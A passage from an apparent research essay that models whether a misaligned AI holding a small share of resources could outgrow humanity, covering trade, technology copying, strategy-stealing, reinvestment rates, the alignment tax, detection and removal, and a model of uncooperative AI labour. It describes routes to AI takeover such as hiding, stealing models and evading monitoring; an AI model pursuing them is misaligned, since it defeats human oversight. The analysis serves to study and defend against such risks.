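The outcome also depends on how trading partners divide the gains. Forethought considers it natural for them to divide the gains so that shares stay constant. Another argument that casts doubt on one party pulling away rests on the assumption that each side of a deal gains the same absolute amount. A small party then grows very fast at first and slows down as its share rises. Suppose that all growth comes from such deals and the total grows by 3% in a year. A holder with 1 unit out of 100 gains 1.5 units, or 150%, while the majority also gains 1.5 units and grows by 1.5%. Once the smaller holder has 25% of the total, it grows by only 6% in such a year, against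 2% for the majority. By our calculation, its share is 25.5% after the total has doubled and 49.5% after the total has grown a hundredfold. It never reaches 50%, because the original gap of 98 units remains. To overtake, the smaller holder would have to take more than half of the gains or find growth that doesn't depend on the majority.

Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, describe another way trade holds shares steady. A country that grows faster than others has more to sell abroad, which pushes down the price of its exports and lowers the return on further investment. It also buys more from other countries, which encourages investment there. In their model, even a little trade gives all countries the same long-run growth rate. Differences in saving and technology make some countries richer than others, but don't make them grow faster forever. Acemoglu and Ventura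 estimate that when a country grows one percentage point faster, the price of its exports relative to its imports falls by 0.6 percentage points.

This brake works only if countries sell different things. An AI that sells the same programming work as other AIs gets the market price, and its sales don't noticeably lower that price until it supplies a large part of the market. The brake would therefore slow it late, though perhaps still before parity.

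In *Trade and Uneven Growth*, Feenstra (1990) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He models two countries that invent new products and trade goods, but the knowledge gained from research stays in the country that did it. Without trade, the country with the larger workforce invents faster. Trade permanently slows invention in the smaller country, and the larger country's share of world spending approaches 100%. In one case that Feenstra solves exactly, the log-odds of that share rise linearly, at a rate that depends on the difference between the two workforces. People in the smaller country may still be better off than without trade, since they can buy what the larger one invents.

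Trade in goods is enough to keep shares stable in Acemoglu and Ventura's model, where a country's size gives it no growth advantage, but not in Feenstra's, where larger countries have one. Feenstra's *Trade and uneven growth* (1996), the later version of his paper, notes that many models in which trade makes growth rates converge assume that knowledge spreads at the same time. An AI with a small share of resources might therefore lose some of it, even while trading freely, if it can buy chips but can't learn how the majority's newest models work.

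The majority might also split up. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could prevent a split within its own country. A bloc formed to exclude a misaligned AI at least has a shared purpose, but the calculations that treat the majority as one holder assume that it stays together.

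### The cost of going it alone

The equations treat output as a single quantity, but an economy needs many different products and no country makes all of them. Chips are the clearest case, since producing them involves many countries. A country that stopped trading would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, already knows.

Forethought replies that a country with more than half of world output could withstand the loss of trade. If it suddenly stopped trading and output everywhere fell to a third, its size relative to the rest would stay the same, and it could still outgrow them. It could also cut its trade ties gradually, which would slow its growth without reducing its output, or get better terms by threatening to stop trading. The loss also matters less if growth is fast. We calculate that recovering from a fall to a third takes 37 years at 3% annual growth,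 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week.

The reply is much weaker for a holder with 1%, because the losses are no longer equal. The majority loses little, since its trading partner makes up only a hundredth of the economy. If the smaller holder's output falls to a third, the size ratio rises from 99 to 297, which adds 1.6 doublings to the 6.6 it already needed. With φ at 0.5, the efficiency advantage it needs rises from 10-fold to 17-fold. An AI with no chip factories may lose even more of its output.

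### Copying the leader's technology

Forethought finds the objection that countries copy each other most convincing. Followers can adopt discoveries that leaders have to make, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made similar systems much easier for others to build just by announcing its o1 model with a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Buyers can take apart chips and robots, and anyone with access to a model can train another one on its answers.

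A leading country that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop its technology from spreading, at the cost of some of its own income. Its companies would be competing to sell their technology abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent this spread. It thinks this would most likely happen through the United States and its allies extending their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

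The value of a technological lead depends on how the lead changes as growth speeds up. In Forethought's equation, two countries with the same efficiency follow the same output curve at different times, with the United Kingdom reaching each level of output 233 years after the United States. That delay stays constant as growth speeds up, but output grows more during it, so the gap in output widens.

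Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead while the distance between them grows. Kokotajlo was correcting his 2019 argument, which had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The lead in time stays constant only if both projects keep all their ideas to themselves. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries that everyone can use, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The leader's advantage in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks a lot.

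At 3% annual growth, a leader three years ahead of its follower has 9% more output. If growth speeds up to one doubling a year and the lead stays at three years, the leader has eight times the follower's output. If the lead instead stays at 9% of output, the leader is less than seven weeks ahead.

Copying the leader takes time, and that time may not shrink as growth speeds up. We calculated how far ahead the leader stays if followers always need six months to copy it.

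| Growth of the leader | Size of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.5% |
| 30% a year | 14% |
| Doubling every year | 41% |
| Doubling every month | 64-fold |

Kokotajlo gives a reason to expect technology to leak less than it did in the past. During the industrial revolution, spies and imitators had decades to steal ideas and a whole economy to steal them from. In a soft takeoff, which Kokotajlo describes as roughly an industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, a single corporation could keep its ideas to itself, and rivals would have only months or a few years to get them. If AI systems do the research, spies may also have no human employees to recruit. And if people have to reverse-engineer what AI has designed, they will work at human speed, however fast the AI works.

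That last point assumes that the copiers have no comparable AI. If they do, the AI that makes invention a hundred times faster should also speed up copying, since a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. A follower whose AI is six months behind falls between these two cases, and its disadvantage depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. Kokotajlo was unsure. He thought faster general progress makes a lead harder to keep, but also that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

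Very small holders may also have too few resources to keep up by imitating larger ones. Feenstra discusses a model by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman in which a poorer region imitates a richer one and both grow faster than they would without trade. This result holds only if the poorer region has enough resources to imitate as fast as the richer one invents. Feenstra expects regions with fewer resources than that to fall behind.

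A misaligned AI can sometimes steal the majority's trained model instead of imitating the majority. We used Epoch AI's simplified economy to calculate how much this would help it. Suppose the majority uses half of its chips for training and half for making more chips. An AI with 1% of the chips steals the majority's current model, so it can use all its chips to make more. At first it grows twice as fast as the majority. But the majority keeps improving its model while the stolen one stays the same, so the AI's share of chips peaks at 1.4% and then falls. If the AI can instead steal every new model as soon as it is trained, it keeps growing twice as fast and overtakes the majority after the majority's chips have doubled 6.6 times.

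Followers who copy technology after a fixed delay can also catch up once the leader has nothing left to discover and stops growing, so the leader's larger share might be temporary. Forethought answers that the leader could use its temporary share to claim resources that nobody owns yet, mainly in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, its share wouldn't rise, but others could no longer reduce it just by copying technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of the energy.

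### One company against the rest of the world

Forethought also asks whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's mental labour once AI does most of that labour. It would then need more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world combined. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company could not buy enough even if it spent $1 trillion a year. It would instead have to build machines that build more machines, and overtake the rest of the world before a rival develops equally good AI.

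Forethought generously assumes that the company already has $1 trillion of capital and that its monopoly lasts another nine months. With one doubling a month, it would end up with

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

The company starts with a 0.25% share, so it needs log₂(400) ≈ 8.6 doublings, or one every 32 days.

This calculation holds the rest of the world at $400 trillion. We repeated it with the rest growing at several steady rates.

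| Yearly growth of the rest of the world | Its capital after nine months | Doubling time the company needs | Company's share after nine monthly doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 trillion | 32 days | 56% |
| 3% | $409 trillion | 32 days | 56% |
| 30% | $487 trillion | 31 days | 51% |
| 2-fold | $673 trillion | 29 days | 43% |
| 2.6-fold | $819 trillion | 28 days | 38% |
| 10-fold | $2,249 trillion | 25 days | 19% |

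If the company doubles every month, it still narrowly meets its deadline when the world economy grows by 30% a year. If the rest of the world doubles every year, the company misses the deadline by about two weeks. Even tenfold growth elsewhere shortens the doubling time the company needs by only a week. Growth elsewhere has little effect on this requirement because the company grows so fast in this example.

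Machines may not be able to double every month. Forethought estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after the arrival of AGI, and thought monthly doubling unlikely at that stage. At one doubling a year, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. In a later note, Forethought said that the relevant moment comes after AI has rapidly improved its own software. The company's AI would be much more capable by then, so Forethought considered fast enough doubling more plausible than it had first thought.

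The company's growth could also be superexponential, with a growth rate that starts low and rises. We calculated how fast its capital must initially grow to multiply 400-fold in nine months, and how long a 400-fold increase takes if growth starts at Forethought's estimate of one doubling a year. In both columns, we assume the rest of the world doesn't grow.

| φ | Doubling time at the start, to finish in nine months | Time needed, starting at one doubling a year |
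|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 months | 8.6 years |
| 0.1 | 1.4 months | 6.5 years |
| 0.5 | 3.3 months | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 6.3 months | 1.4 years |

Acceleration greatly lowers the growth rate needed at the start. But a company that starts at one doubling a year would still need its monopoly to last at least 17 months, and considerably longer if φ is below 1.

If a rival catches up before then, the company loses its efficiency advantage. Any positive φ then favours the larger side, so the company falls behind again if it stands alone while the rest of the world trades as one bloc. If it trades with the bloc on equal terms, it keeps the share it has reached but gains no more.

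A company can protect its technology more easily than a country can, because a single management can refuse sales that would give it away. The company would still need other companies' machines and knowledge to grow this fast, and those companies could demand a large share of the profits. It would also have to keep governments from intervening, which they would have strong reasons to do because factories on that scale can make weapons. Forethought considers the whole scenario plausible but unlikely.

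## Estimating the smaller holder's growth edge

The calculations so far have assumed a growth edge and worked out its consequences. Some argue that a misaligned AI would have no edge, because humans with aligned AI can use any method that works for the misaligned one.

### Ninety-nine copies of the smaller holder

The argument goes back to a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, each player chooses an action and the players then divide a fixed total. The division can depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, but not on who the players are, so two players who swap actions also swap payoffs. Taylor proves that a coalition of 99% of the players can secure at least 99% of the total on average if it knows the strategy of the remaining 1%.

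The coalition splits into 99 groups, each as large as its opponent, and each group chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the opponent. The game then has 100 groups that behave alike, so each can expect 1% of the total. In a contest of growth, the smaller holder's expected share therefore stays at 1%, as it would if its growth edge were zero.

The guarantee applies only to the expected share. If the 1% holder stakes everything on a plan with one chance in a hundred of winning all the world's resources, its expected share is still 1%, but it could take over.

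The coalition also has to be large enough to form groups of the right size. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can't get more than half of the total. Such a coalition can form only one group as large as its opponent. Rounding down to a whole number of groups hardly matters when the coalition has 99% of the players.

Small coalitions have no guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, only players who choose the most popular action get anything. A coalition with more than half of the players can agree on one of a thousand actions at random, leaving an outsider a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it.

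Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption builds on this theorem. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano does not prove that the real world resembles Taylor's games.

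### Where copying fails

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes three obstacles. Humans may not know what the AI is doing, they may be unable to do it themselves, or it may be of no use to anyone with human values.

Wei Dai pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post that a misaligned AI could hide its methods, as investment firms do from competitors. Christiano replied that he imagines the aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find a strategy, rather than watching the rival and copying it. The term "strategy stealing" comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy that the other player could have used, without having to see it. Wei Dai suggested "strategy matching" as a clearer name.

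This reply also addresses a difficulty Taylor noticed. The best action for gaining resources depends on one's circumstances, such as location, so copying a rival's action exactly may be worthless. If one company buys the best site for a power station, a second can't buy it too, but it can use the same method to look for the next best site.

Knowing a method doesn't help a copier who can't carry it out. Xu gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by searching through far more moves than a person can. Similarly, a hedge fund might know that its competitor trains a machine-learning model on market data but lack the engineers to do the same. It wouldn't need them if it had the competitor's code and data. Humans with an aligned AI as capable as the misaligned one could search as many moves as it does, so in the AI case this obstacle depends largely on how capable aligned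 AI is.

The values obstacle is harder to remove. An AI might gain power by killing all humans, but humans can't gain power that way. Xu suggests they might still copy the way of thinking that led the AI to its plan and apply it to a plan of their own. Christiano adds that people may have scruples about how they acquire resources. He thinks strong scruples probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone without them.

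Humans may also fail to form the 99 groups. AIs with simple, explicit goals might combine their efforts more easily than people do. Christiano thinks that people who want flexible influence have adequate ways to cooperate. For example, they could hold a lottery that concentrates influence in a few hands, and bargain beforehand about what the winner will do with it.

Wei Dai's most persistent objection was that an aligned AI that defers to its users follows their judgement about what to pursue, while an unaligned AI plans for the long term with superhuman skill. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may know that the program is getting the better positions and still be unable to stop it without letting another program choose every move.

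Christiano answered that users would ask their AI to acquire influence they could use later and to keep them in control of it. They wouldn't give the AI narrow instructions such as starting a car company. If users expect other agents' resources to prove more useful than their own, an AI that wants to satisfy them will go after the same resources. The two did not settle the matter, and Christiano said he might be missing something.

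Christiano's answer seems right for users who let their AI decide which resources to pursue, but they can do that safely only if the AI is aligned. He accordingly ranks AI misalignment as the most important way the assumption could fail. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. He also notes that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it.

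How long an edge lasts depends on which of these obstacles causes it. A secret method gives an edge until somebody else finds it, and a difference in skill lasts until aligned AI catches up. A difference in what the two sides are willing to do, such as how much of their income they spend, could last indefinitely.

### Reinvesting a larger part of income

People use most of their income for living, while an AI whose goal lies in the distant future could reinvest everything it earns. Suppose that both holders earn the same return on each unit of resources. A holder's growth rate is then

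growth rate = return × share of income reinvested.

The return cancels when we divide one growth rate by the other, so the rate multiple k is the AI's reinvested share divided by the majority's. If the AI reinvests everything and the majority reinvests a quarter, k is 4. Starting from a 1% share, the AI then reaches parity after the majority's resources have doubled log₂(99) / 3 = 2.2 times. Starting from 0.1%, it takes 3.3 doublings.

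We calculated what happens if the majority reinvests more or less than a quarter. We used the same return in every row, chosen so that a majority reinvesting a quarter grows by 3% a year. The AI grows by 12.6% a year in every row.

| Share the majority reinvests | Majority's yearly growth | k | Majority doublings from 1% | Majority doublings from 0.1% | Years from 1% | Years from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
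| 10% | 1.2% | 10 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 43 | 65 |
| 25% | 3.0% | 4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 52 | 78 |
| 50% | 6.1% | 2 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 78 | 117 |
| 75% | 9.3% | 1.33 | 20 | 30 | 155 | 234 |
| 90% | 11.2% | 1.11 | 60 | 90 | 389 | 584 |
| 100% | 12.6% | 1 | never | never | never | never |

The smaller holder's growth edge is the return multiplied by the share of income the majority consumes, so if the majority cuts its consumption from 50% to 25% of income, the time to parity doubles. When the majority raises its reinvestment from a quarter to half of its income, the number of times it doubles before parity triples, but the number of years rises only by half because each doubling takes half as long.

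In an explosive economy the return is much higher. If reinvesting a quarter gives the majority 30% growth, the AI grows 2.9-fold a year and needs 5.8 years to reach parity from 1%. If the majority reinvests half instead, parity takes three years longer.

Wear on equipment raises k, the ratio of the two growth rates, but doesn't change how long the AI takes to catch up. Suppose that resources earn 20% a year and that replacing worn-out equipment takes 4% a year. A majority that reinvests a quarter of its income puts back 5% and grows by 1%, while an AI that reinvests everything grows by 16%. That makes k 16 instead of 4. But wear takes the same 4% from both, so the AI's edge is still 15 percentage points. If these percentages are continuous rates, an AI that starts with 1% of all resources reaches parity after 31 years, with or without wear.

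An AI may also be unable to reinvest everything. If it spends 40% of its income on staying hidden, k falls from 4 to 2.4 and parity takes 4.7 majority doublings. An AI that spends all its income on making paperclips now is even less dangerous, because it reinvests nothing.

### Who does the saving

Christiano discusses a similar case and gets a much smaller effect. In his case, an AI with 1% of resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. He thinks the AI might end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%, and he calls this a one-time advantage. In our table, an AI facing a majority that reinvests a tenth overtakes it before the majority has doubled.

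The two results differ because they distribute the saving differently. Suppose that of the majority's 99 units, 9.9 belong to people who reinvest everything and the other 89.1 to people who spend all their income. The savers' holdings grow as fast as the AI's, while the spenders' don't grow. The AI's share therefore rises towards

1 / (1 + 9.9) = 9.2%

and stops there, close to Christiano's figure. If every person instead reinvests a tenth of their income, nobody grows as fast as the AI and it overtakes all of them together.

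The average saving rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger. If a majority initially reinvests a quarter of its income because full savers own a quarter of its resources, the AI's share never passes 3.9%. If every member of the majority instead reinvests a quarter of their income, k = 4. Long-lived endowments and companies that pay no dividends could act as full savers for humanity, as long as they keep reinvesting and remain under human control.

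Wei Dai objected that people might decide on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long term, and that even the milder result, a one-time loss, could forfeit much of the universe's value. Christiano replied that he does worry about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future.

Christiano suggests that a majority could tax away the savers' advantage. With k at 4 and the majority growing by 3% a year, we calculate that a yearly tax of 8.5% on everything the AI owns would cancel its growth edge. If the majority grows by 30% a year, the tax would have to be 54%. The majority would have to find the AI's property before taxing it, and a general tax on savers would also fall on the humans who are keeping pace with the AI.

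### The most patient savers

Economists have studied a closely related contest since 1928, when Frank Ramsey conjectured that differences in patience would eventually divide society into two classes. Becker formally proved this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). Mitra and Sorger proved a stronger version for Ramsey's original continuous-time model in *On Ramsey's conjecture* (2013). They showed that if there are finitely many households and none can borrow, the most patient one owns all of the capital after some finite time.

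The result follows from how households respond to the return on saving. A household builds up savings while the return is higher than the rate at which it discounts the future, and runs them down when the return is lower. As capital accumulates, its return falls. The least patient households stop saving first, and eventually only the most patient household still wants to hold capital. Takashi Hayashi, an economist at the University of Glasgow, notes that even if the interest rate never falls, some households' wealth shrinks to nothing or to a subsistence level while that of others grows without limit.

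This is harsher than the calculation with fixed saving shares, where the majority keeps getting richer in absolute terms while its share shrinks. In Ramsey's economy, the impatient households end up with no capital, even if they start out rich or are only slightly less patient than the winner. They can still live on their wages, but wages would be little help if AI had taken over most of the work.

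According to the abstract, the theorem guarantees the outcome only in finite time, which could be centuries if the difference in patience is small. The theorem also applies to private households with fixed preferences, but a government that foresaw the outcome could tax capital or save on its citizens' behalf.

The result can change when newcomers keep arriving. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model population growth as the entry of new people who start with nothing. Depending on the conditions, the economy settles either into Ramsey's outcome or into one where less patient people also keep some capital.

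### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance or speed that developers give up to keep their AI aligned. If it lowers the majority's growth rate by 10%, it has the same effect as the tax on growth discussed earlier. In that case k is 1.11, and the smaller holder reaches parity after about 60 majority doublings if it starts with a 1% share, or about 90 if it starts with 0.1%.

Sixty doublings take about 1,400 years at 3% annual growth, 158 years at 30%, and 43 years if the majority grows 2.6-fold a year. We also calculated how large the tax would have to be for a 1% holder to reach parity in ten years. If the majority grows by 3% a year after the tax, the tax must cut its growth rate by 94%. The cut is 64% if the majority grows by 30% a year after the tax, and 32% if it grows 2.6-fold.

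How much a safety measure helps the smaller holder depends on whether it only reduces the majority's effective size or also slows its growth. If aligned AI simply gets 10% less work out of each chip, the size ratio falls once, from 99 to 89, and the smaller holder has 0.15 fewer doublings to make up. But the lost work might have funded new chips, in which case the majority also grows more slowly. If the majority's income falls by 10% and it cuts consumption and reinvestment in proportion, its growth rate also falls by 10%. If it keeps its consumption unchanged, the whole loss comes out of reinvestment. A majority that earned 100 units and reinvested 25 now earns 90 and reinvests 15, so its growth rate falls by 40%.

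Safety checks that take a fixed amount of time slow growth by a larger proportion when growth is faster. Suppose the majority has to stop for a month of testing each time its resources double, and the misaligned AI doesn't. We calculated the effect for three speeds of growth, with the AI starting from a 1% share.

| Doubling time without tests | Doubling time with tests | k | Majority doublings to parity | Years to parity |
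|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 23 years and 1 month | 1.004 | 1,830 | 42,000 |
| 8.7 months | 9.7 months | 1.11 | 58 | 47 |
| 2 months | 3 months | 1.5 | 13 | 3.3 |

In today's economy, a month of testing barely sets the majority back, but at a doubling time of two months it could let the smaller holder overtake the majority in just over three years. To prevent this, the majority would have to test faster as growth accelerates, or keep expanding during the tests.

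The effects of reinvestment and alignment on relative growth multiply. If the majority reinvests a quarter of its income and also loses a tenth of its growth rate to alignment, k is 4 × 1.11 = 4.4. The alignment tax barely matters here, shortening the time to parity only from 2.2 majority doublings to 1.9. If both holders reinvested all their income, the tax would be the smaller holder's entire growth edge.

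A misaligned AI is handicapped too, since it may have to hide, pay more for what it buys and manage without legal protection. If these handicaps halve its return, the combined multiple falls from 4.4 to 2.2 and parity takes 5.4 majority doublings. They would remove the edge completely only if they cut its return by more than three quarters. This assumes that the AI can still trade for what it can't make.

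### Entries and removals

A misaligned AI can gain resources from outside as well as through its own growth. This can happen when a developer accidentally trains another misaligned model, or when people hand over control of their money. Christiano told Wei Dai that he is particularly concerned about people giving resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seems like a good idea at the time. The majority can also reduce the misaligned side's resources by finding such systems and shutting them down.

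Let x be the misaligned side's resources divided by the majority's, so that x is 1 at parity. Let i be the yearly inflow, as a fraction of the majority's resources, and let d be the majority's growth rate minus the misaligned side's. Then x changes each year by

dx/dt = i − d × x.

The first term is constant, while the second grows with x. If d is positive, x rises until the two terms are equal and settles at i / d. A steady inflow therefore keeps a slower-growing side from disappearing, but that side reaches parity only if i is at least as large as d. The equation treats the inflow as new resources. If it comes from the majority's holdings instead, the plateau is slightly higher.

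Removals increase d, because shutting down a steady fraction of the misaligned side each year has the same effect on it as slower growth. We calculated the results for an inflow of 0.5% of the majority's resources a year, starting with no misaligned AI.

| Misaligned side's growth rate minus the majority's, after removals | Share at which it settles | Years to get halfway to the plateau | Years to parity |
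|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 1.0% | 1.4 | never |
| −0.20 | 2.4% | 3.5 | never |
| −0.10 | 4.8% | 6.9 | never |
| −0.05 | 9.1% | 14 | never |
| −0.02 | 20% | 35 | never |
| 0 | no plateau | – | 200 |
| +0.05 | no plateau | – | 48 |
| +0.10 | no plateau | – | 30 |

Steady removals can make the misaligned side's share level off before it overtakes the majority. With a growth edge of 0.05 and no removals, the misaligned side reaches parity after 48 years. If the majority finds and removes about 14% of the misaligned side each year, the misaligned side's net growth rate is 0.10 below the majority's and its share settles at 4.8%. But if the majority removes half of the misaligned side once and then stops, the share climbs back to wherever it was heading before.

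The final share is very sensitive to the growth disadvantage when the two growth rates are close. Reducing the disadvantage from 0.50 to 0.20 adds just over one percentage point to the final share, while reducing it from 0.05 to 0.02, a change one-tenth as large, adds eleven points.

When the misaligned side has an edge, an inflow can substitute for a starting share. With an inflow of 0.1% a year and an edge of 0.10, the misaligned side reaches parity in 46 years, almost exactly as long as it would take with the same edge, an initial holding of 1% and no inflow. The majority here could face the same danger whether misaligned AI starts with nothing or with 1%.

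### A model of AI that builds AI

EleutherAI's 2026 model applies entries and removals to the AI labour that builds new AI systems. It divides this labour into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Uncooperative work is work that developers would object to if they could examine it fully, and that tends to make later systems behave the same way. A single AI system can contribute to both pools if it cooperates on most tasks and misbehaves on a few, so the pools do not represent separate owners of chips.

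The uncooperative pool's share, q, follows the equation

q′ = γ × (Fᵤ / F − q),

where F is all new AI labour and Fᵤ is the part of it that is uncooperative. The share moves towards the fraction of new production that the uncooperative pool captures. The symbol q′ means the change in q while total AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7. As with majority doublings, faster progress speeds up the path without changing it. The constant γ, which EleutherAI sets at 1.75, describes how quickly new systems replace old ones. It affects how fast the share moves but not where it settles.

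Some new uncooperative labour leaks from cooperative work, as when developers accidentally train a model to misbehave. EleutherAI estimates this leakage at 6.2% of what cooperative AI and human developers produce. Existing uncooperative labour produces the rest. Developers catch and correct some of each.

EleutherAI assumes as a baseline, before any corrections, that both pools are equally good at reproducing themselves. One reason is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that each pool could copy the other's methods. The other is that developers carry over much of their training process from one generation of models to the next. EleutherAI describes neither reason as decisive. Uncooperative AI might do better by living off cooperative work, or worse because it has to act in secret.

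The uncooperative share starts at 5%. EleutherAI derives this figure from an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% and a guess that developers see half of all misbehaviour. In the central case, the share rises and settles at about 25%.

The rise comes from AI replacing humans in the work of building AI. At the start, there are five units of human labour for every unit of AI labour. We calculate that, for each unit of AI labour, leakage then produces 0.37 units of uncooperative work, while the uncooperative pool produces only 0.05. After corrections, about 5% of new production is uncooperative, so the uncooperative share stays near 5%. As human labour becomes insignificant, the pool's own reproduction starts to matter.

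The two-term equation gives the new plateau. While 100 units of cooperative labour add 96 units to their own pool, they leak 5 units into the uncooperative pool. In the same time, 100 units of uncooperative labour add only 81 units to their own pool, because developers correct the other 19. The inflow is 5 and the growth disadvantage is 96 − 81 = 15, so the uncooperative pool settles at 5/15, or a third, of the size of the cooperative pool, which is a 25% share of the total.

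The climb is slow by the standards of AI progress. On EleutherAI's central path, the share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour equals human labour, and 20% only after more than five years. When EleutherAI repeatedly drew the uncertain numbers at random, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of cases.

Any one of these changes would keep the central case below EleutherAI's 10% threshold:

- leakage at about half of the estimated rate
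- uncooperative work that reproduces itself about 30% less effectively than cooperative work
- about three times as much effort on monitoring
- corrections of known misbehaviour about six times as fast.

Faster corrections have a limited effect because developers can correct only what they have noticed. Even extremely fast corrections leave the share at about 8%. The initial share doesn't affect the long-run plateau, which depends on the flows. In the time-to-parity formula, by contrast, a smaller starting share always delays parity.

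Much higher leakage would be very hard to control. EleutherAI tested a leakage rate of 90%, which it considers a fair reading of AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI company builds a system that turns against it. At that rate, developers would have to become 30 times more productive at both monitoring and correction to hold the uncooperative share at just over 10%.

The evidence for these numbers is weak. The model treats all observed misbehaviour as self-reproducing, but EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* describes today's uncooperative behaviour as almost all leakage. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the plateau falls from 25% to about 1.5%. David Johnston, who built the model, writes in *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* that he doesn't put much weight on its outputs as predictions.

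The most worrying result is that a small change removes the plateau. Johnston reports that the uncooperative pool takes over completely if uncooperative work reproduces itself just 3–4% more effectively than in the central case. In a slow economy without entries, a 10% alignment tax is too small to matter for centuries. But if the tax made cooperative work reproduce itself 10% less effectively, uncooperative work would have an 11% advantage, about three times what a takeover requires in Johnston's model.

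## Checking the method against overtakings that happened

The time-to-parity formula is exact if the growth edge stays constant, so its accuracy in practice depends on how long real edges last. Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI is a useful test because Epoch AI published a forecast of it.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

In January 2024, OpenAI's annualised revenue was fifteen times Anthropic's, according to Arcade's *How Anthropic Surpassed OpenAI in Revenue, and What It Means*. Anthropic therefore had about 6% of the two companies' combined revenue and needed 3.9 relative doublings to draw level, compared with 6.6 for a holder that starts at 1%. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning about $21 billion a year and Anthropic about $9 billion, a ratio of 2.3, which left 1.2 doublings to go.

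In February 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to each company's revenue, starting when that company first reported $1 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was growing 10-fold a year (90% confidence interval 8 to 12) and OpenAI's 3.4-fold (3.3 to 3.6). Both curves fitted the data very closely. If these trends continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026 at about $43 billion a year, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. That interval covers only the statistical noise in the data, not the chance that growth speeds up or slows down.

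Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had already slowed. A curve that bends in July 2025, with revenue growing 7-fold a year afterward, fit the data better by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. It projected that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's in December 2026. The companies were more cautious. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI was budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold growth or less.

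We applied the time-to-parity formula to the revenue figures for the end of 2025.

| Yearly growth, Anthropic and OpenAI | Growth edge | Months to crossing | Date by the formula | Date given by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold and 3.4-fold | 1.08 | 9 | October 2026 | August 2026 |
| 7-fold and 3.4-fold | 0.72 | 14 | March 2027 | December 2026 |
| 4-fold and 2.2-fold | 0.60 | 17 | June 2027 | 2026 or 2027 |

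The formula's dates are two or three months later than Epoch AI's because the formula starts from a larger size ratio. The reported revenues give a ratio of 2.3 at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's fitted curves give a ratio near 2.

Anthropic passed OpenAI before any of these dates. On 12 February, Anthropic announced a run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a year) of $14 billion, according to a collection of its announcements by the software developer Willison (2026). On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) reported that its run rate had passed $30 billion. At about the same time, OpenAI disclosed revenue of $2 billion a month, according to the industry blog SaaStr, or $24 billion a year. If Anthropic's run rate grew smoothly between its two announcements, it passed OpenAI's in late March.

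That is inside Epoch AI's interval, but in February the crossing was forecast to be six months away, and it came in less than two. By our calculation, about three quarters of the error came from Anthropic growing faster than its fitted curve in early 2026, and the rest from OpenAI growing more slowly than its own. The curve with the bend had more support in the earlier data but gave the worse forecast.

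A forecast made at the start of 2025 would have covered a longer climb. The size ratio had fallen from 15 to 5.5 in 2024, an edge of 1.0. If that edge had been assumed to last, the formula would have predicted a crossing in September 2026, about six months late. But the prediction depends heavily on the starting ratio, which is uncertain. Arcade puts Anthropic's revenue at roughly $87 million at the start of 2024, and You and Bye put the two companies' combined revenue at $2.1 billion, which implies a ratio of 23 instead of 15. With that ratio, the edge in 2024 was 1.4 and the predicted crossing moves to March 2026, almost exactly when it happened.

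### What the companies count as revenue

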